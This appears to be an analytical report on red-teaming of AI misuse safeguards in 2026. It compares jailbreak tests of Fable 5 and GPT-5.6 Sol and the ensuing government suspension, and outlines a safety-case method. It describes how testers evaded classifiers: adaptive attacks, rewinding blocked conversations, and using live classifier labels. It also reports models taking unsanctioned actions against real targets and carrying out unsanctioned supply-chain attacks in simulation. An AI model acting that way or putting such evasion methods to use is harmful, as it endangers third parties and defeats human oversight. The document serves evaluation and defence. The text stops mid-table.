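Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse have the same two-stage design as Anthropic's 2026 biological classifiers, a probe followed by a larger classifier. When the system blocks an exchange, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and the company searches past conversations for signs of misuse. For these searches, it began keeping all customer data from the model for 30 days.

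Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. The margin is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material that is probably harmless. According to the launch post, more than 95% of sessions ran without any switch to Opus 4.8.

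The system card gives one figure for how the classifiers perform when nobody is trying to evade them. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks about attacking the engine inside the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 sessions, a miss rate of 0.7%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so a session that counts as caught may still have produced something useful to an attacker.

### Tests before release

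For the attack tests, Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks and chose ones that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. So if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to finish a task, the safeguards were probably the reason, not a lack of ability. The card separates task-specific jailbreaks, which get one task done, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable.

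| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single cyberattack questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
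| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days, plus earlier work | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No jailbreak on one ransomware task |
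| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single-message request answered |

The results in the first and last rows differ because the two groups used different kinds of attack, though both sent single messages to the launch version. The partner used fixed attacks, jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI's team adapted its attack to the system and developed a new jailbreak in a few hours.

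Unlike OpenAI's 2025 cards, the card gives UK AISI's findings in the institute's own words. UK AISI stressed that the results were interim, that the testing window was short, and that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. It therefore warned against using the times it reported to compare Fable 5 with other systems. It had not reliably extracted complete long tasks, but it was working on changes to the attack that might do so, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

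The bounty had two successes in 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%, while the automated attacker succeeded on 5% of tasks. Much of the difference comes from the units, because the bounty rate is per attempt and the automated rate is per task, with up to 400 turns allowed on each task. The automated attacker could also rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Bounty participants could not rewind, and they had no API access to automate their attacks. Real customers can use the API, so the automated test was closer to what a capable attacker could do.

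Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. The system card itemises little more than 1,000 hours, nearly all from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but each model needs its own probe, so the two systems were not identical. The card's section on these tests includes no results from the US government.

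### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass in the days after the launch and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, written for Fortune magazine, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including other companies' models.

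On Friday 12 June the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and offered no further details.

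The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could access either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

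Anthropic later said that the Amazon researchers' technique had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Nobody has shown that the technique worked on a wide range of attack tasks.

### Was the bypass serious?

The government's case rests on the purpose of the safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without protection, and only the safeguards separated the public version from the restricted one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5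 had been jailbroken* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this within days, foreign adversaries could too.

The tests before release give this case some support that its advocates did not use. UK AISI's jailbreak also started out limited, and its experts extended it to several steps of longer attacks in about two days. A narrow bypass can be the first stage of a broader one, so if a government waits for proof of a universal jailbreak, an attacker may develop one first.

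The case for the remedy is weaker. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and no developer has such guardrails. In 2025, UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass, so the Amazon finding can't fully explain the directive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their discussions of the Fable bypass. The suspicion concerns who had access to the restricted model, which tests of Fable 5's classifiers don't measure.

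Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, which covers work that Anthropic blocks out of caution but does not regard as dangerous in itself.

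Anthropic also argued that its strategy already assumed people would find jailbreaks. It aimed to keep them either narrow or very resource-intensive to develop, and to catch attackers through monitoring. It also said that if the government applied the same rule to every company, recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported examples did no harm, but much weaker evidence about the technique itself. Success on a task easy enough for Haiku 4.5 doesn't show whether Fable 5 was working at Opus level or at Mythos level. To find out, someone would have to use the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete, such as the Firefox exploits on which Opus 4.8 nearly always fails. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.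 The Amazon report is not public either, so outsiders can't check how hard its examples were.

### Outside assessments

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the only detailed outside reading of the Amazon paper. Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the paper at Anthropic's request. She concluded that it showed no guardrail bypass, only the finding, fixing and testing that software defenders do every day. In her view, nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

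Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of the Mythos class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Their letter is therefore informed opinion about such models in general, and her reading is the only independent check on the paper.

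*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreak reports, also tested the model and found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The company's count was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The drop from 130 is progress against techniques already in circulation, but the count doesn't measure how much each one unlocks.

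Nicola Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges reviewed every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results on cyber tasks, because Fable 5's new classifiers cover only a few subjects, and attackers face fewer layers on most other harmful requests.

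The same distinction arose with another jailbreak claimed soon after the launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that its classifiers run separately from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers. That is a fair description of layered safeguards, so a screenshot of a compliant answer is poor evidence that the whole system failed, unless the classifiers should have blocked that answer.

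### The replacement classifier

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. This implies a miss rate under 1% for one layer against one known technique, which shows that Anthropic fixed a particular weakness.

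The 99% figure doesn't show how the classifier performs against someone who knows about it and adapts. The likelihood filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment was perfect against a fixed attack but useless against an adaptive one. A classifier trained on examples of a behaviour should generalise better than that filter did, but only an adaptive test could show how much better. Anthropic has not published how many attempts the figure is based on or how much it varied them.

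The 99% figure also can't be used to calculate a miss rate for the whole stack. Multiplying the new classifier's miss rate by another layer's requires that layer's miss rate on the same attempts. The Amazon technique had already got past the other layers that act in real time, so their combined miss rate on those attempts was close to 100%, and the new classifier supplies nearly all the protection against them. The 99% figure doesn't apply to other techniques, which get through at the same rate as before, less anything the new classifier happens to catch.

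Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not give a rate. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders while adversaries keep working.

Users had already complained about the launch version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures. If the model was equally accurate throughout, the safeguards stopped about 40% of these harmless exam questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of longer tasks, the published pass rates imply that the safeguards sent roughly 15% of tasks to Opus 4.8. False refusal rates depend on the test material as much as miss rates do.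 The 40% and 15% figures are far above the share of sessions affected in Anthropic's data, because ordinary users seldom ask graduate-level chemistry questions.

Anthropic is the only public source for the government's verdict on the safeguards. It says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine also attributes the verdict to Anthropic. CAISI has published no figures, methods or testing hours that would let others assess the verdict. One reason may be that, according to reports relayed in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

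If Anthropic relayed the verdict accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the directive. The Amazon researchers had bypassed the earlier safeguards, and CAISI's own department had imposed controls because of that bypass. CAISI's testers and the officials who wrote the directive seem to have meant different things by "strong safeguards."

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

In the bounty, a jailbreak succeeded if it completed hacking tasks, and the main result was whether one jailbreak worked across most of them. The Amazon researchers only needed to make the model perform one blocked behaviour. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about how many blocked behaviours the model can still be made to perform.

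A rough calculation shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that a stack is meant to block 1,000 distinct kinds of request, and that for each kind there is a 0.5% chance that somebody finds a way through in the first week. The chance that at least one kind gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Yet each jailbreak might work for only one kind, and an attacker who needs twenty kinds for a real operation would be no closer to having them. (The numbers are invented, and real weaknesses would be less independent than this.)

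Anthropic's own bounty produced two task-specific jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, or one every 500 hours. If the public found jailbreaks in Fable 5 at the same rate, a thousand people spending an hour each would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. A rate based on two successes is very uncertain, but this evidence suggests that a narrow bypass within days of release was likely. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position in June if it had published that expectation as a number and described what such a bypass would expose.

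The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours was also weaker evidence than it sounded. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, and at that rate another 1,000 hours of attacks by the public would very probably produce at least one. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, which is further evidence of strength, although the model had been available for only three days.

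The disagreement was partly about what "universal" means. Anthropic's launch post limited its claim to long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and credited UK AISI with progress towards a universal jailbreak. The 12 June statement dropped that limit and said no tester had found one. UK AISI's jailbreak for single messages worked in several areas of hacking. It might have counted as universal under a definition like that of Timm and colleagues, who require success more than 75% of the time in one domain, but the institute did not report how often it succeeded. Anthropic had a reason for its stricter test, since an agent that carries out a whole attack is more dangerous than a chatbot that answers questions about one. But a reader of the June statement would not know that the claim depended on the length of the task.

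Testing of Anthropic's 2026 biological classifiers had also turned up narrower jailbreaks but no universal one, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes in its analysis of the incident. That earlier result caused no dispute because nobody had proposed withdrawing a model over it. After June, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

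### What Fable 5.1 allows

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to its system card, Anthropic designed the new model's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do was identify vulnerabilities. The change does not show that Anthropic now permits the model to demonstrate an exploit.

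Anthropic had always described this kind of work as borderline, so the change is consistent with its position in June. It also makes the two models harder to compare. Getting a model to list the flaws in a piece of code would have counted as a bypass in June, but in September it was an ordinary use of the product. If attacks by bounty participants or automated attackers succeed less often on Fable 5.1, some of the improvement could be because fewer tasks are forbidden. To compare the two stacks, testers would have to run the same tasks on both and score only those that both are meant to block.

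## GPT-5.6 Sol: two outside tests with opposite results

In the summer of 2026, two outside groups attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got opposite results. UK AISI tested the model before its public release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. FAR.AI attacked it the week after release with 1,500 prepared jailbreaks, and none was universal for cyberattacks or any other kind of harm.

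Both groups attacked the complete system, so neither had to assume anything about how the layers' failures overlap. The results can both be right, because UK AISI showed that working jailbreaks existed, while FAR.AI showed only that none of the 1,500 it tried worked.

### The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol

At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*). It released the model publicly on 9 July, along with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

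The stack keeps the two monitors from OpenAI's earlier models, a topic classifier that feeds a reasoning monitor. OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. Either kind of classifier can send content to the reasoning monitor, so the first stage now misses less. But the reasoning monitor still limits what the two stages can catch together, and OpenAI says it performs about as well as GPT-5.5's.

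In 2025 OpenAI published separate catch rates for the two monitors but no combined rate. For GPT-5.6 it published the combined rate, measured on deliberately difficult examples.

| Domain | Caught in the prompt | Caught in the reply | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the other two, so they presumably count an exchange as caught if the monitors flag either the prompt or the reply. If all three columns cover the same examples, the prompt check and the reply check can be treated as two layers. For cybersecurity, 5% of harmful exchanges would get past both layers if their misses were independent. The measured figure is 19.4%, almost four times as high. This implies a correlation of about 0.82 between the layers' misses, close to the maximum of 0.87 for layers with these miss rates.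 The prompt check caught only about 4% of what the reply check missed. In biology, the prompt check caught about half of what the reply check missed, and the correlation was about 0.39.

Some overlap is unsurprising, since the same monitors check two parts of one conversation. OpenAI tried to "decorrelate" failures in other layers by training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, but it doesn't report how much correlation remains.

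These figures come from prepared examples, with nobody adapting to the monitors. They are still consistent with UK AISI's findings, because the monitors did worse in cybersecurity, where UK AISI reported its jailbreaks. But the monitors may have done worse there only because the examples were harder.

### UK AISI's tests before release

UK AISI worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system in response. Its testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled their messages. OpenAI calls this partial view of the system's inner workings grey-box access.

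By the time of release, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

By OpenAI's own reasoning, jailbreaks like these are the most dangerous kind. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each turn would greatly increase the effort an attack takes and make the model less effective. It therefore worries less about jailbreaks that unlock one task. An attacker with one of UK AISI's jailbreaks for long tasks would avoid most of that extra effort.

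OpenAI replied that real attackers would not have the testers' access, and that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. The second point is weaker than OpenAI's claim that, before launch, it mitigated all the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, which had similar access from 3 June. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI expects further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks, so it released the model expecting more of them.

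The card doesn't report the number of rounds, the number of testers, their total hours or the success rate a jailbreak needed to count as universal. The "often within hours" figure therefore can't be added to UK AISI's earlier trend, in which the time needed for a biological jailbreak rose from minutes to hours.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

On 29 July FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares models from four companies under the same 1,500 attacks. Timm and colleagues started from 67 jailbreak techniques. They adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from combinations that tend to work.

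The team tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half the requests stated a harmful aim plainly, and the other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage were run on all 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the final stage.

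| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also gave up no universal jailbreaks.

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is a lower bound at 95% confidence, not money that FAR.AI spent. The same figure appears for every model and domain where the random search found no jailbreaks, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't show which of those models is stronger.

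FAR.AI says the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold, but that comparison seems to mix two methods. The $14,200 lower bound comes from a stricter calculation, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and discounts near-duplicates. By that method, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where random search succeeded, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The lower bound is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok 4.5. The models rank in the same order under both methods, and the true gap could be larger because $14,200 is only a minimum.

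The grading also made errors. Three automated graders scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply satisfied all three. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this method counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

An attack counts as universal only if it passes a 75% threshold, so successes that the graders miss can change the result. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But grading errors may partly explain the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. In cyber, the graders missed only 11%,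 so an attack would need a true success rate of about 85% to pass. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain why none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol in that domain.

### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, developers must protect their models well enough that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can do this with defences that others have described publicly and already use. The leaderboard report recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and training models to prioritise developers' instructions over users'.

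According to FAR.AI, a failure shows that a model has weaknesses competitors already know how to prevent, but a pass shows only that it resisted one sample of accessible attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health."

This caution is reasonable. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each search is expensive to run, but they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test also covers only chat, not long tasks with tools. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct.

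Although the bar is low, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet it when buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models need their limited testing time. The standard may become less informative with use, because FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, and they can now patch the techniques it describes. If a model passes next year, its developer may have built stronger safeguards or only blocked those techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

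### What differed between the tests

| Factor | UK AISI | FAR.AI | Does the published record settle its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Policy text, monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | Ordinary API, replies only | No |
| Attacks | Developed during the tests | Prepared in advance, mostly from public techniques | Largely |
| Skill | Specialist team | One red-teamer chose 500 of the attacks | No |
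| Budget | Often hours per jailbreak, total unpublished | About 60,000 prompts in the first screen | Only that FAR.AI's failure wasn't due to a small number of attempts |
| Success | No published threshold; included long agent tasks | More than 75% of a domain's requests, in chat | Partly |
| Version | Before release, changing between rounds | After release | No |

Access probably helped UK AISI a lot, because live classifier labels let an attacker work on the layers one at a time. FAR.AI's attacks did not use this feedback. But inside access speeds up the search for a weakness that already exists, and OpenAI has not shown how much longer an outsider would need to find it. UK AISI's earlier boundary point attack worked from outside, although it took months to develop. UK AISI could measure the effect of access by giving a second team of similar skill only the ordinary API.

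The best-supported explanation is that UK AISI developed new attacks, while FAR.AI used fixed ones. Tests of Claude Fable 5 before its suspension in June showed the same contrast. Its launch safeguards held against public jailbreaks but not against one that UK AISI developed within hours. UK AISI also had other advantages in those tests, so the kind of attack may not fully explain the difference.

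FAR.AI's results show how much human skill can matter, at least against weaker safeguards. The expert red-teamer's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against GPT-5.6 Sol both rates were zero, so skill in combining known techniques was not enough. But the red-teamer wrote one set of attacks for all the models, spread evenly across 23 basic strategies to test a broad range, rather than spending a day on one model and following up whatever seemed to work.

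The number of attempts doesn't explain FAR.AI's failure. Its first screen tried each of 1,500 attacks on 40 requests, or 60,000 prompts per model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and UK AISI still found its own within hours. The timing of OpenAI's searches relative to UK AISI's rounds is unclear, so some of UK AISI's successes may have come before OpenAI applied its findings.

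The groups also defined success differently. FAR.AI required a 75% success rate on separate chat requests. OpenAI gives no threshold for UK AISI's jailbreaks. It required private testers' jailbreaks to produce prohibited content on "multiple examples", then tried them on longer tasks. UK AISI's Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information over many interactions. UK AISI may therefore have accepted jailbreaks that worked on fewer kinds of request, but some of them had to keep working through much longer tasks than FAR.AI's.

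The tests also used different requests. FAR.AI's cyber requests covered subjects such as stolen credentials, malware and network intrusion. OpenAI's examples of what UK AISI obtained are vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which are much closer to security professionals' everyday work. A classifier has to allow more of that work, so it may be easier to bypass on those subjects. This is a guess, because neither group published GPT-5.6 Sol results by type of cyber request.

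Finally, FAR.AI may never have attacked a version that UK AISI broke. Before 9 July, UK AISI reported its findings and OpenAI worked to fix them. FAR.AI started in the week of 13 July. GPT-5.5 has a similar history. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak before the April release, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and FAR.AI found none around the end of June. In both cases, the patches could explain the difference, but so could stronger methods at UK AISI.

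Patches alone may not explain the opposite results. They could explain why UK AISI's jailbreaks no longer work, but FAR.AI didn't use those jailbreaks. Patches would explain FAR.AI's result only if its attacks would have worked on the earlier version, and nobody has published a test of that. OpenAI could run the 1,500 attacks against an archived copy of the June system. UK AISI could also attack the released system again, and OpenAI says it is committed to further testing with the institute.

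FAR.AI had tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, so OpenAI may have blocked some of FAR.AI's techniques long before the leaderboard. Outsiders have little chance of finding out. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements keep jailbreak findings private and that companies have an incentive to play down how severe the findings are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, and they note that established organisations face these problems as well as independent researchers.

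### Tests with a layer switched off

Some tests remove layers on purpose, and their results are easy to mistake for failures of the whole system. Testers switch off a classifier to learn what the model can do or tends to do, since a blocked task would hide its ability. The result measures the model with its remaining layers. Measuring the missing layer's effect requires running the same test again with that layer on.

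OpenAI tested the best jailbreak its automated search found on CyberGym, a set of real-world security tasks for AI agents, and published results with blocking on and off. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% early in the red teaming, so the blocking layers stopped about 88% of what the jailbroken model could otherwise do. After further fixes, the success rate was 0%, but that result applies to one known attack, and UK AISI developed others.

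The same numbers suggest that refusal training contributed little on these tasks and that nearly all the protection came from the layers outside the model. The model completed almost 84% of the tasks with no jailbreak and no blocking, so it can't have refused many.

An incident during UK AISI's own testing shows how a result without classifiers can mislead. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. The institute told CyberScoop that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public." Because nobody had to get past the classifiers, the incident is evidence about what the models may do without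 them, not evidence that the classifiers fail.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. UK AISI found that in simulations Astra more often carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on.

The finding is about what the model tends to do, not whether an attacker can get past its safeguards. It doesn't show how often the deployed system would carry out such an attack, which also depends on how many attempts the classifiers would miss. The 19.4% miss rate for GPT-5.6's monitors can't be used here, because OpenAI measured it on a different model and different material. Because the attacks were unsanctioned, the prompt might also contain no harmful request for a monitor to catch.

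In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a separate safety overview, OpenAI claims that Astra's safeguards resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the overview, OpenAI says it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The check against old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses have come back. The automated attacks are better evidence about new weaknesses, but OpenAI ran them itself, and UK AISI's success with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that specialists can find universal jailbreaks even after a very large automated search.

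Astra's safeguards also depend more on who is using the model. *Path to Astra* lists the layers as refusal training, classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. OpenAI has now connected account monitoring to refusals by training Astra to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI could already block suspicious accounts more strictly and give vetted security professionals looser limits. A single residual rate therefore no longer describes what each user can get from the model. If OpenAI exempts testers from flagging, as it exempted UK AISI from bans in 2025, they will face weaker refusals than a real attacker who has been flagged.

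## From test results to a safety argument: the UK institute's worked example

A developer has to decide whether to release a model and whether to keep it on the market even when test results conflict, as the two outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol did. In February 2025, UK AISI proposed a way to make these decisions in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In May, the institute and several collaborators published a second proposal, a worked example of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

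### The five principles

The AI Security Institute presents the principles as steps for a developer to take in order.

1. State the requirements. The developer rewrites its policies as claims about the safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The requirement should name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.
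2. Plan the safeguards. The developer lists its system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, and its access safeguards, which keep attackers away from the system altogether. It also lists maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
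4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism and, where possible, publishes a redacted version.

The third step allows for both layer tests and end-to-end tests. The fifth step is harder, because a developer can document everything carefully and still not know how much evidence is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI said the open questions were which metrics to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk.

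### An imaginary product and its red team

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) answers those questions for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could give real help with some kind of large-scale harm. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, customer identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily patching. It has to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured, for example, in deaths or financial damage.

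Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering the steps toward the harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team can't train the safeguards on it.

Red teamers then try to get the requests answered. They may word a request however they like, take the requests in any order, and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's answer.

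The developer draws a curve for each red teamer that relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled, rather than calculating an attack success rate. The time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak would be one point on such a curve. After that point, the curve shows how long each further request takes, which could be minutes if the jailbreak keeps working or hours if the developer keeps patching it. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

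### From effort to expected harm

An uplift model estimates how much more harm attackers could cause with the assistant than without it. Clymer and colleagues' model has seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
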